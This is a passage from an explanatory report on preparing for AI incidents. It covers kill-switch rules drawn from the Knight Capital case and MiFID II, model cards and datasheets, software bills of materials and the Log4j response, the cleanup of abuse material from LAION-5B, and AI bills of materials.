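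The rule relies on automatic limits that apply before an order leaves the firm, which makes sense at 1,500 trades a second. It does not mention a kill switch. The SEC nevertheless found that Knight had broken the rule's general requirement for risk controls and supervisory procedures, partly because its staff had no guidance on disconnecting. Other brokers could learn from the SEC's order that regulators expected a plan for shutting systems down, which the rule did not spell out.

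Knight's compliance work resembled a poor model inventory. The written description of its controls left out important trading systems for months. Its first assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Because the assessment did not examine what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, even a complete list would not have shown which controls were missing.

### The European kill functionality

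The European Union explicitly requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. The requirement is in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which sets detailed technical standards under the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), the EU's main law on financial markets. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the markets it uses, an ability the regulation calls "kill functionality". The article has applied since 3 January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*.

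An unexecuted order is one still waiting at the market for a buyer or seller. Cancelling it does not reverse completed trades, so this power would not have undone Knight's 4 million. Nor does it necessarily stop the algorithm from sending more orders. The standards separately require arrangements to shut down the algorithm or trading system without disrupting the market, and to manage the remaining orders and positions.

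To cancel some orders and leave others, a firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order.

Under the standards, each firm writes its own policy on who may use the kill functionality, but compliance staff must either have access or be able at all times to reach someone who does. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator ESMA, allows a firm to combine several switches and procedures instead of using a single button, provided that one decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. This requirement is useful for any organization with many systems, because it makes the switches work together without dictating how to build them.

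Several other provisions support the switch:

- After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system disables itself until a designated employee turns it back on.
- Monitoring systems raise an alert within five seconds of the event.
- The firm tests its emergency contact channels, including those for use outside trading hours, and reviews and tests its continuity arrangements every year.
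- For each material software change, the firm records when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it.

A record of changes might not have saved Knight, because it can list new code as installed even when one server never received it. Someone has to check the servers themselves to find the missing installation.

EU trading venues must have their own kill switch, which serves as a backup if a firm's own switch fails. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks because it technically cannot do so itself, if the venue's list of orders contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended trading access.

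### Applying the trading rules to AI

The organizational parts of these rules transfer easily to AI. The insurer could let either the head of claims or the risk analyst turn off coverage answers, make sure one of them is always reachable, and require a person to approve the restart. Tracing output to its source also transfers but takes more work. The insurer would have to store the model version, system prompt and retrieved documents with each reply to find every answer that used the outdated policy. AI companies later built flags into their own products, and legislators have proposed shutdown duties for AI developers.

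Automatic limits are harder to transfer to the assistant. Software can easily recognize an order for a hundred times the usual number of shares, but it can't easily tell a sentence that wrongly refuses cover for a burst pipe from one that correctly refuses cover for a flood. The insurer could count refusals and pause the assistant if they doubled within an hour, but by then dozens of customers would have received the wrong answer. Limits suit the classifier better because it can trigger payments, and the insurer can cap the daily total of payments made without human approval.

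The biggest difference is what the switch can cancel. A queued payment or unsent letter can still be cancelled, like an unexecuted order, and the insurer could add a delay to allow time for this. A chat reply reaches the customer within seconds, and no switch can recall it after that. Knight could at least sell its unwanted shares, at a loss, and it had a record of every trade. A customer who believed the assistant may have paid a plumber and never filed a claim, so the insurer would have only the chat log to search, if it kept one.

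## Model documentation and software bills of materials, 2018 to 2022

A kill switch can stop a faulty AI system, but responders need to know what the system consists of to repair it or to find others with the same fault. From 2018, AI researchers proposed standard documents for describing datasets and models. The equivalent for ordinary software was the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components. In 2021 the US government defined what an SBOM should contain. Five months later, a serious flaw in a widely used component tested how useful these lists were.

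### Datasheets for datasets

In electronics, even a simple capacitor comes with a datasheet that describes how it behaves and how to use it. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that the creators of every dataset write a similar document, answering a little over 50 questions in seven groups. The right-hand column shows how the invented insurer might answer them for the past claims used to train its classifier.

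| Group | What the creators explain | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who made the dataset, for whom and why | Data science team, for the claims department, to train the classifier |
| Composition | What it contains, what is missing, known errors | 80,000 home-insurance claims; very few honest storm claims |
| Collection | How, when and from whom the data came, and whether those people agreed | Claims database, 2021 to 2025; customers received a privacy notice |
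| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What changed, and whether the raw data survives | Names removed; handlers' decisions became the labels; raw claims kept |
| Uses | Past uses, and uses to avoid | Sorting claims; not for setting prices |
| Distribution | Who may have it and on what terms | Nobody outside the company |
| Maintenance | Whom to contact, and how users learn of corrections | Lead data scientist; corrections go out by email |

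The second row would help the responder whose classifier sends too many storm claims to the fraud team. If its training data included few honest storm claims, the classifier may have learned to associate storm claims in general with fraud.

Gebru and colleagues, however, intended datasheets to make creators think carefully about their data and to help users choose suitable data, not to help responders. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the process, because creators would not reflect on their data if software filled in the form. They also stated that datasheets are not meant for tracking provenance or versions, or for proving what a dataset contains. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that the format already covers some of what security staff need and lacks only a few questions.

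Companies may also be reluctant to answer datasheet questions. When Gebru and colleagues tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. After advice from outside lawyers, the researchers also stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. They acknowledged that a datasheet could expose its publisher to legal risk, which gives a company a reason to be vague about where its data came from.

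### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a document of one or two pages to accompany each released model. It has nine sections:

- **Model details:** the developer, date, version, type and licence, and where to send questions.
- **Intended use:** the expected uses and users, and uses the model does not suit.
- **Factors:** groups of people, equipment or conditions that may affect performance.
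- **Metrics:** how the developer measured performance, and why that way.
- **Evaluation data:** the datasets used for testing.
- **Training data:** the same information for training, where the developer can give it.
- **Quantitative analyses:** test results for each group and for combinations of groups.
- **Ethical considerations:** sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken to reduce them.
- **Caveats and recommendations:** anything else a user should know.

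The emphasis on groups came from failures that average scores had hidden. For example, commercial face-recognition systems had higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for other groups, which users discovered only after the systems were in use.

The version number is probably the most useful item on a model card during an incident, because it lets a reader match known bugs to the right version. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The classifier's first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth did much better. The operator of a website still running the first version could learn from this card that the problem was known and that a newer version might fix it.

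The same card is less helpful about training data, which it describes as proprietary and as including comments from online forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that some developers could not disclose more, but asked them for at least basic details of the groups represented in the data. They also warned that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty.

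### Searching the cards in an emergency

Suppose the publisher of a collection of forum comments announces that thousands of its labels are wrong. A company with 200 models needs to know which were trained on that collection, so its staff search the model cards for the collection's name. They will miss any card that describes the data only as "comments from online forums". They will also find cards for models that developers only tested on the collection, and the bad labels did not alter those models. The card for a fine-tuned model may name only the model it started from, so staff must also check that model's card, and perhaps the card of the model before that.

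One person could do this for one model in an afternoon, but not for 200 models in the first hour of an incident. The relevant facts may not be in the card. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found them scattered across card text, repository settings, files and outside links on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets.

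Many developers write no model card, or leave most of it blank. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found in *What's documented in AI?* that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 had a card, but that these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They then used keywords to check which sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
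|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only about a third of the training sections discussed the training data. The others covered matters such as the settings of the training run. Roughly a quarter of all cards therefore included some information about the data, and even those may not name the dataset.

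Lack of time only partly excuses poor documentation. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each took about 40 minutes. But incident responders often need facts that only the developer knows, and an outsider can't supply those.

Smaller studies suggest that fine-tuned models and rarely downloaded datasets have the least documentation. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports that a third of language models had no card, and that fine-tunes were the least likely type of release to have one. Yang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, found that 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models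 and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 dataset cards and found that only 18% documented the source of the data. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports better results, with evaluation metrics in more than 90% of cards, but it covers only 100 cards.

The gaps remained in 2026. Erfan and colleagues took 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads, and used a tool to convert their documentation into machine-readable records. The records listed a dataset for 38,542 models (39%) and included a meaningful description for only 211. The tool may have missed some descriptions, but an incident responder using the same records would miss them too.

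### Software bills of materials

Makers of ordinary software have a similar problem, because most programs contain components that other people wrote. On 12 May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, on improving the nation's cybersecurity. Among other measures, it called for a definition of the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM) and created a board to review major cyber incidents.

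The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, published the definition on 12 July. It had seven data fields:

- the component's supplier
- its name
- its version
- other identifiers for looking it up in databases
- its relationship to the components it depends on
- the author of the SBOM
- the date and time of the SBOM

The definition also covered practices, such as producing a new SBOM for each release and marking gaps in the author's knowledge. The original version required only top-level components, those a program uses directly, and not the components inside them, according to an appendix to *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

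The field for relationships lets a computer build a dependency graph, a map of which components contain which others. Part of the graph for the insurer's claims website might look like this, with each item containing the items indented below it:

```
claims website
    web form library
    document search program
        file reader
            Log4j 2.14.1
```

Suppose a security notice announces a flaw in every version of Log4j before 2.15.0. A program searches all the insurer's SBOMs for those versions, finds 2.14.1, and follows the links up through the file reader and the search program to the claims website. The insurer now knows that the website is affected and that the fix must come from the supplier of the search program. With complete SBOMs for all its software, the insurer could find out in minutes whether it was affected. If the SBOM covered only top-level components, it would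 list the search program but not Log4j, and the insurer could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

### Log4Shell, December 2021

Log4j is a free component that programs written in Java use to log their activity. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit. In 2013 they accepted a new feature that, under some conditions, made Log4j treat text in a log message as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. Because programs often log what visitors type, an attacker could type a specially written line into a website and make Log4j fetch and run the attacker's code.

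An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw, later nicknamed Log4Shell, on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, and Apache released a fix the next day. The flaw received a severity score of 10 out of 10. Five days after it became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit it.

The new Cyber Safety Review Board took the Log4j event as its first case. Its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reported that developers had built Log4j into thousands of other software packages, so a company could easily be running it without having chosen it. Apache did not know who used it, and there was no comprehensive list of the products that contained it. Defenders searched with scanners and hastily written scripts, questioned their suppliers, and consulted a public list of affected products that the government and volunteers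 compiled during the emergency.

The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that responding to Log4j often took organizations weeks or months of work, though it gave no average for how long they took to find the software. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, including both the search and repairs, about as much as 16 people work in a year. When the board published its review in July 2022, many organizations still had not fixed every copy, and it expected vulnerable copies to remain for a decade or longer. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, so much of the known burden was the defenders' time.

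The board spoke to groups representing organizations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having found vulnerable copies of Log4j that way. The board attributed this to inconsistent descriptions of the fields, missing version numbers and a lack of software for reading SBOMs automatically. The missing version numbers were a particular problem because researchers kept finding further flaws. Apache released four updates between 10 and 28 December, so a copy that had just been updated might need updating again within days.

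The Log4j vulnerability was a severe test of the SBOM standard, which was only five months old, and it mostly showed how few organizations were ready to use it. Wider adoption might not have been enough, because an SBOM could meet the 2021 minimum and still omit a copy of Log4j three levels down in a product's dependencies. The board found that the organizations that responded best already understood where they used Log4j and had well-established ways of managing their systems. Their experience is good evidence that the information an SBOM should contain is useful, but not that the SBOMs of the time were.

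CISA and 17 partner agencies worldwide addressed several of these weaknesses in the updated minimum elements of 29 July 2026. There are now 17 data fields, and the ten new ones include a hash of each component, its licence, the author's digital signature, and the tool that produced the SBOM. Under the update, authors should list every component at every level and say whether any missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. The elements remain guidance and create no new legal requirements. CISA says SBOMs significantly shorten the response to a new flaw. This is plausible if the lists are complete, though the Log4j review offers no support for it.

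Even an SBOM that met the new standard could have large gaps for the insurer's classifier. It would list the software that runs the model, but its author may leave out files that are not code. Those would certainly include the claims used to train the model, and arguably its weights. CISA suggests that adding information from model cards could be useful, and leaves the details to separate G7 guidance on AI.

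### A checklist from 2020

A year before the executive order, a law firm that also employed technical specialists published a checklist for AI incidents. Its preparation phase included much of what later guides recommend, such as standardized documentation of each model's technical specifications, the sensitivity of its data, the people to contact about it and data on its normal operation.

The documentation should also estimate how much disconnecting the model would disrupt the business. Neither model cards nor the 2011 banking guidance included this estimate, which may be what a manager most wants in the first hour of an incident. The insurer might note that without the classifier, its staff would have to sort 600 claims a day by hand, and customers due a quick payment would wait two days longer. A manager could weigh that delay against the harm of leaving a faulty model running.

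The checklist also told organizations to build a model kill switch, monitor their models, and give people ways to appeal or override a model's decisions. It said they should decide in advance when to "watch and learn" from an attacker and when to "disrupt and disconnect". They should also list their models and keep backup copies offline, where an intruder who has tampered with the running version can't reach them.

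The checklist included three of the four items from NIST's incident guide that matter most for AI: a list of assets, a baseline of normal activity and clean copies. It omitted the fourth item, hashes.

The checklist also did not ask by name for the base model, datasets or software libraries behind a model, though the heading of technical specifications could cover them. An insurer could complete every item and still not know whether a faulty public dataset affected it. Offline backups do not help with a hosted model, because the insurer never has a copy. The checklist did not mention system prompts or stores of documents, which few companies had in 2020.

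The checklist also covered shutdown in little detail. A claims handler who can override a decision can correct one claim, but the checklist's preparations included no fallback for the rest. It called for clear roles but did not require the insurer to name who could use the kill switch or approve a restart. Its preparation phase did not include a test of the switch, so the insurer could tick that item even if nobody had ever tried it.

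## Abuse material in the LAION-5B dataset, 2023 to 2026

The search for Log4j was slow because companies had no lists of what their software contained. A similar search began in AI in December 2023, when a researcher reported that LAION-5B, a dataset used to train popular image generators, linked to images of child sexual abuse. Its users needed to know which images they had downloaded and which models they had trained on them. They could not tell from the dataset's name alone, and most could not legally open the images to check.

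### Billions of links and no images

LAION, short for Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, is a German nonprofit that publishes free datasets and models for AI research. Its dataset LAION-5B, assembled in 2022, has about 5.8 billion entries. Each entry contains an image's web address, caption and dimensions, along with a few automatic estimates, such as how likely the image is to be sexually explicit. The addresses came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and the captions came from the text that pages supply for people who cannot see an image. LAION used a model to discard entries whose caption did not match the image.

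The dataset lists the web addresses of images but doesn't contain the images themselves. To train a model on it, a developer runs a program that downloads whatever is at each address that day. Web pages change and disappear, so developers who downloaded LAION-5B a year apart ended up with different collections. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said that about 30% of the addresses checked in late 2023 were dead. Some developers probably still had copies of images from those addresses.

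LAION knew of the risk by 2021, when a researcher asked on its public chat server how it handled illegal material. Its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, replied that distributing a link to such material could be deemed illegal. He said LAION had tried to remove such links, but "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). In August 2022 a user reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, which hosted a copy of the dataset. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers answered that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway.

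LAION had filtered the entries with keywords and its own model. Thiel argued that a child-protection organization could have helped LAION remove every known abuse image while assembling the dataset, because such organizations keep lists for this purpose.

### Searching without looking

Thiel began the search in about September 2023, after the AI researcher Alex Champandard passed on a suspicious entry. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods that let computers recognize abuse images without anyone at Stanford seeing them. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

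Two of the methods use hashes. The hashes described so far are cryptographic, so changing a single pixel prevents a match. A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks and stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses it. Child-protection organizations keep lists of both kinds for images they have identified.

The search went roughly as follows:

1. Thiel selected entries that LAION's own software had rated as probably explicit and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetched each image and compared its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images.
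2. The matches went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may view such images. They confirmed the real ones and discarded mistakes.
3. Thiel then looked for similar images using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image's content, so that images with similar content have similar numbers. In one segment of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 further candidates, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. Candidates went back to PhotoDNA.
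4. A classifier from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn scored images that PhotoDNA did not recognize, and the Canadian Centre checked the most suspicious.
5. Thiel compared the cryptographic hashes in the dataset's records with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such material in the United States.

The study found 3,226 suspected instances, or one in about 1.8 million entries, and outside organizations validated 1,008 of them. Thiel called the total a significant undercount because hash lists are incomplete, classifiers make mistakes, and nobody could examine images whose links had died. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times as high. The dead links support an increase of perhaps 30 to 50%, and the rest of Thiel's estimate is a guess.

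The search was possible only because LAION had published its dataset. Thiel suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees, but no outsider could test their training data in this way.

### Eight months to a clean version

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and an earlier, smaller dataset, LAION-400M, on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the study. It asked everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect material. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers had already reported the image addresses to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre, and the images themselves were being removed.

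LAION complained that it had learned of the study from Bloomberg, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. LAION (2024) contrasted this with computer security, where researchers usually warn an organization before going public. LAION has a fair point that with earlier notice it would have taken the list offline sooner, but this would not have recalled the copies that other people held.

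LAION then obtained hash lists from the Canadian Centre, Thiel and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that finds and removes abuse images online.

| Date in 2024 | Supplier | Hashes supplied | Links matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February | Internet Watch Foundation | 1.5 million | 11 |
| 20 March | Canadian Centre | 14 million | 1,129 |
| 26 March | Internet Watch Foundation (longer list) | 2.2 million | 18, including the first 11 |
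| 24 April | Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

Some links matched more than one list, so there were 2,236 distinct links in total. LAION removed them all and published the resulting dataset as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024, with about 5.5 billion entries.

LAION could match these lists without visiting any suspect links because it had computed hashes of the dataset's images in March 2023. Their original purpose was to stop anyone from inserting a false image into the dataset by changing what a link led to. Without those hashes, LAION would have had to download the images again, including the illegal ones, or ask an organization with legal permission to do so.

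Computers can match hashes quickly, so most of the eight months probably went to other things. LAION received the first full list two months after the takedown, although it already had a partnership with the Internet Watch Foundation. The release came four months after the last list, and LAION does not explain that gap. A dataset publisher that had arranged access to the lists in advance could have started matching on the first day.

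LAION describes 2,236 as a strict upper bound on the links to abuse images known to its partners. Many of the links were probably dead, so fewer still worked. But cryptographic hashes miss resized copies, and hash lists omit images that nobody has reported. At least 1,400 of Thiel's hashes matched nothing in LAION's records, again without explanation. The figure is therefore a good count of the exact copies LAION could recognize, but it only weakly supports LAION's claim to have refuted higher estimates.

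### Cleaning the old copies

If LAION had removed only the suspect links, anyone could have compared the corrected list with the original to obtain a directory of abuse images. Software suppliers do not have this problem when they publish corrections. Thiel had hoped to get the links removed when he began the study, but came to doubt that anyone could do so safely.

LAION responded by also removing many harmless entries. The main version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million entries that its software flagged as suspicious, and a stricter version leaves out 176 million. Someone with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete every entry that no longer appears. On average, about one in 29,000 deleted entries would be a link that matched the hash lists, and the person deleting them would not find out which ones matched.

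The comparison works on links, so a developer who has kept billions of downloaded images but no longer knows which link each came from would have to compare file hashes instead.

Human Rights Watch (2024) found ordinary personal photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset, and LAION removed links that the group reported. These photos were legal, so no list of abuse images included them, and somebody had to find them by hand.

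### Models already trained on the data

Deleting links from the dataset did not change models already trained on it. During training, each image slightly adjusts the model's weights, and afterwards the model uses those weights without consulting the dataset. Deleting a link also leaves the original picture on its website, as a LAION spokesperson pointed out to Fortune (2024), and does not remove the copies on developers' disks.

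The developer can train a new model without the images or withdraw the old one. A company that runs the model on its own computers can also block certain requests and check the output, as Stability AI said it did for the Stable Diffusion image generators it hosted. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without those filters.

Thiel was most worried about Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model that generates images from text. Stability AI said that another company, Runway, released it, and that Stability trained its own models on a filtered part of LAION-5B. Thiel said the first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset that included explicit images of adults and ordinary images of children. Because a model can combine the two, Stable Diffusion might have been able to produce abuse images even if its training data had contained none.

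That makes the effect of the illegal images hard to isolate. Thiel concluded that they probably had some influence, but not necessarily a drastic one. Thiel also considered repeated copies of an image a problem, particularly because they could reinforce a specific victim's likeness. LAION-5B contained an estimated 700 million duplicate images, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) cites experiments in which Stable Diffusion reproduced some training images almost exactly. Nobody seems to have shown this for the illegal images, and a test would risk producing illegal material.

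Developers and platforms were slow to withdraw the models. Thiel's report advised platforms to stop offering versions of Stable Diffusion that lacked safeguards, according to Fortune (2023). Nine days after publication, Thiel estimated there were thousands of models derived from version 1.5 and knew of none that had been removed. Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, one day before LAION released its clean dataset. Runway called this a planned retirement of unmaintained models, but a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company about the model a few days earlier, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

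Copies already downloaded kept working. In November 2024, a Thorn case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) still described derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the tools offenders used most. By 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission had required companies in five cases to delete models built on improperly obtained data. Such an order can work when only one company holds the model, but the only reliable time to act on an open-weight model is before its release.

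### Three levels of provenance record

Suppose the invented insurer had also used pictures downloaded through LAION-5B in early 2023 to train a model that assesses photographs of storm damage. When news of the abuse material breaks in December, the records its engineers kept determine what its responder can establish.

| Record | What the responder can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
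| Dataset's name and version | The model is exposed to the problem | Whether the engineers used any suspect entry |
| List of links, with download dates | Which suspect images they may have downloaded | Whether each link worked that day, and what it led to |
| Hashes of the downloaded files | Which known images they did download | Altered copies, and images not yet on any list |

The dataset's name is the quickest detail to search, and a standard AIBOM has a field for it. An organization with 200 models can use the name to find the three that need attention. But a match on the name easily overstates the problem. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* states that any model trained on the dataset was trained on abusive material, which does not follow if the developer used only part of the dataset. The insurer's pictures of damaged roofs, for example, might include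 none of the suspect entries.

Similar names also cause confusion about which model was trained on which dataset. Thiel's study listed Google's Imagen among the models trained on LAION data. Google replied that only the first research version had used LAION-400M, that it had never released that version, and that no version had used LAION-5B. In 2025, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* nevertheless listed Imagen among the models whose developers had disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. A record of the exact model and dataset versions would have shown which dataset each version of Imagen had used.

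With a list of the links the insurer used, the responder can check each one against Re-LAION-5B. If they all still appear there, the insurer used none of the 2,236 suspect links, and the responder can settle the question in an afternoon. If a few are missing, they may be suspect or may be among the 65 million entries that LAION removed as a precaution. The responder also can't tell whether a missing link was already dead when the engineers tried it.

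Hashes of the files can show which pictures arrived. The engineers need to compute them before resizing the pictures for training, because resizing changes a cryptographic hash. They also need to hash each file separately, because one hash for the whole collection would only show whether the collection had changed. An organization such as the Canadian Centre could then compare the hashes with its list without either side sending an image. It could repeat the check when its list grows, even if the insurer has since deleted the pictures.

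The hashes LAION used for most of its matching are 16 bytes each, so storing hashes for all 5.8 billion entries would take about 93 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The engineers should also record which files went into each training run, since they may have discarded some after downloading them.

Many developers no longer disclose even the names of their training datasets. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that it is hard to tell how far current image generators rely on LAION's datasets, because developers have become wary of disclosing their training data. LAION's openness exposed it to a scandal that more secretive developers avoided, which gives others a reason to publish less. A developer that kept a detailed record privately would avoid much of that risk and still help its own incident responders, but the record would not help companies that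 had built on its model.

### The law against looking

Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most of the world (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). In the United States, according to 404 Media, viewing or searching for them is also a federal crime, even for researchers with good intentions. An engineer who suspects that a dataset contains such images could therefore break the law by opening a suspect file, copying it as evidence or sending it to a colleague, all of which are normal steps in a security investigation.

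A few organizations have permission to handle abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation has an agreement with British prosecutors that lets its staff view and hold it. Two researchers at Purdue University have law-enforcement status and work in a locked, monitored room inside a police facility. Stanford had no such permission, so it relied on PhotoDNA and the Canadian Centre.

The law also gives companies little reason to search. American online services must report apparent abuse images to NCMEC once they know of them, but they have no general duty to look. Bryce Westlake, a forensic scientist, told 404 Media that dataset builders probably ignore the problem because they have no solution and would have to act once they drew attention to it. Before the Stanford study, many people in the field had heard that LAION-5B contained abuse images, but nobody had measured how many. Thiel said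 afterwards that nobody was quite sure how the law applied to someone holding a thousand illegal pictures among nearly six billion.

The U.S. Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) would have NIST write a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting abuse images in scraped training data. The bill would remove part of the deterrent to this work by protecting developers and data collectors who follow the framework from related lawsuits, except in cases such as gross negligence or intentional misconduct. It would not permit them to possess the images, and it would not cover companies that only deploy AI. BillTrack50's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) shows no progress since the bill went to committee in July 2025.

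An organization that trains models on scraped images has to prepare for abuse material in the data before it downloads anything. It needs access to a hash-matching service, a contact at a child-protection organization, legal advice on what to do with a match, and a rule that staff do not open suspect files.

### Other datasets, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported on NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to train software to detect nudity. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes nearly 680 images of minors that the centre's staff knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims. NudeNet contains the pictures themselves, so everyone who downloaded the full dataset received the same ones. Knowing that someone has NudeNet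 therefore reveals much more about which pictures they hold than knowing that they have LAION-5B.

The dataset had been available on a file-sharing site for academics since June 2019. The Canadian Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. It reviewed 50 of these works and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier. A search for the dataset's name could miss many of the 29, because researchers using a ready-made classifier may record only the classifier's name. The site removed the images after the Canadian Centre sent it a notice, more than six years after the dataset appeared.

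By then the largest developers were checking their data before training. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan training data and had reported suspected abuse images to NCMEC, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in The Star. Meta and Anthropic said they search too, and Anthropic said it had not reported any such material from its training data. A data scientist at Thorn described "a big shift" over the previous year in requests for help cleaning datasets.

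NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. Most came from Amazon, which had found hash matches in data from outside sources. Amazon said it removed the material before training. But its reports contained almost no information about where the images came from, so NCMEC could not trace them or try to have them taken down. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting service, called the reports "inactionable". Other companies sent few reports, but these included enough detail to pass on to the police.

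Amazon said the way it sourced the data left it without the details NCMEC needed. It also said it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Amazon did not explain how it obtained the data, so outsiders can't judge whether it could have kept the original web addresses. If it could have, storing them with the files would have made many of those reports usable.

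The missing detail also misled the public. NCMEC's form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked both for images that AI had produced and for real photographs in training data. For half a year, journalists and politicians took Amazon's 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 as evidence of a surge in AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that none of the reports concerned an AI-generated image. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports contained neither the file nor its hash. Amazon had also set its matching so broadly that a high percentage of the reports were false alarms, which NCMEC learned only in January 2026.

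Hash matching still finds only images that someone has already identified. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for recognizing new ones, free to organizations that apply and can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). Rodriguez and colleagues welcomed its model card, because platforms had until then relied on a handful of classifiers whose makers published little about how well they worked. Published error rates matter a good deal for training data. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless images, a scan of 5.8 billion images would produce about 580,000 false alarms, and only people with legal permission to look could sort them out.

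## AI bills of materials, 2023 to 2026

When the news about LAION-5B broke, companies had no standard record of which of their models had used the dataset. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM), which lists a system's models and datasets along with its ordinary software, could provide one. In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published an agreed list of what an AIBOM should contain. Software can already generate AIBOMs in bulk, but most have large gaps.

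### From CISA's statement to the G7 list

In August 2023 CISA argued that because AI is software, SBOMs should cover AI models and their dependencies, including data. In *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), a memo for the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson quote that statement as part of a growing consensus. Friedman had earlier led the US government's work on SBOMs.

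Computers can search these lists only if the lists follow a common format. CISA names two in wide use, SPDX and CycloneDX. The Linux Foundation runs SPDX, and OWASP develops CycloneDX with the standards body Ecma International. The maintainers of both have added ways to describe models, datasets and their origins. CycloneDX lists a model like any other component, with a name, a version and an identifier, and adds fields for details such as its datasets and known limitations. A common format standardizes how suppliers record these facts, but it doesn't determine which facts every supplier should provide.

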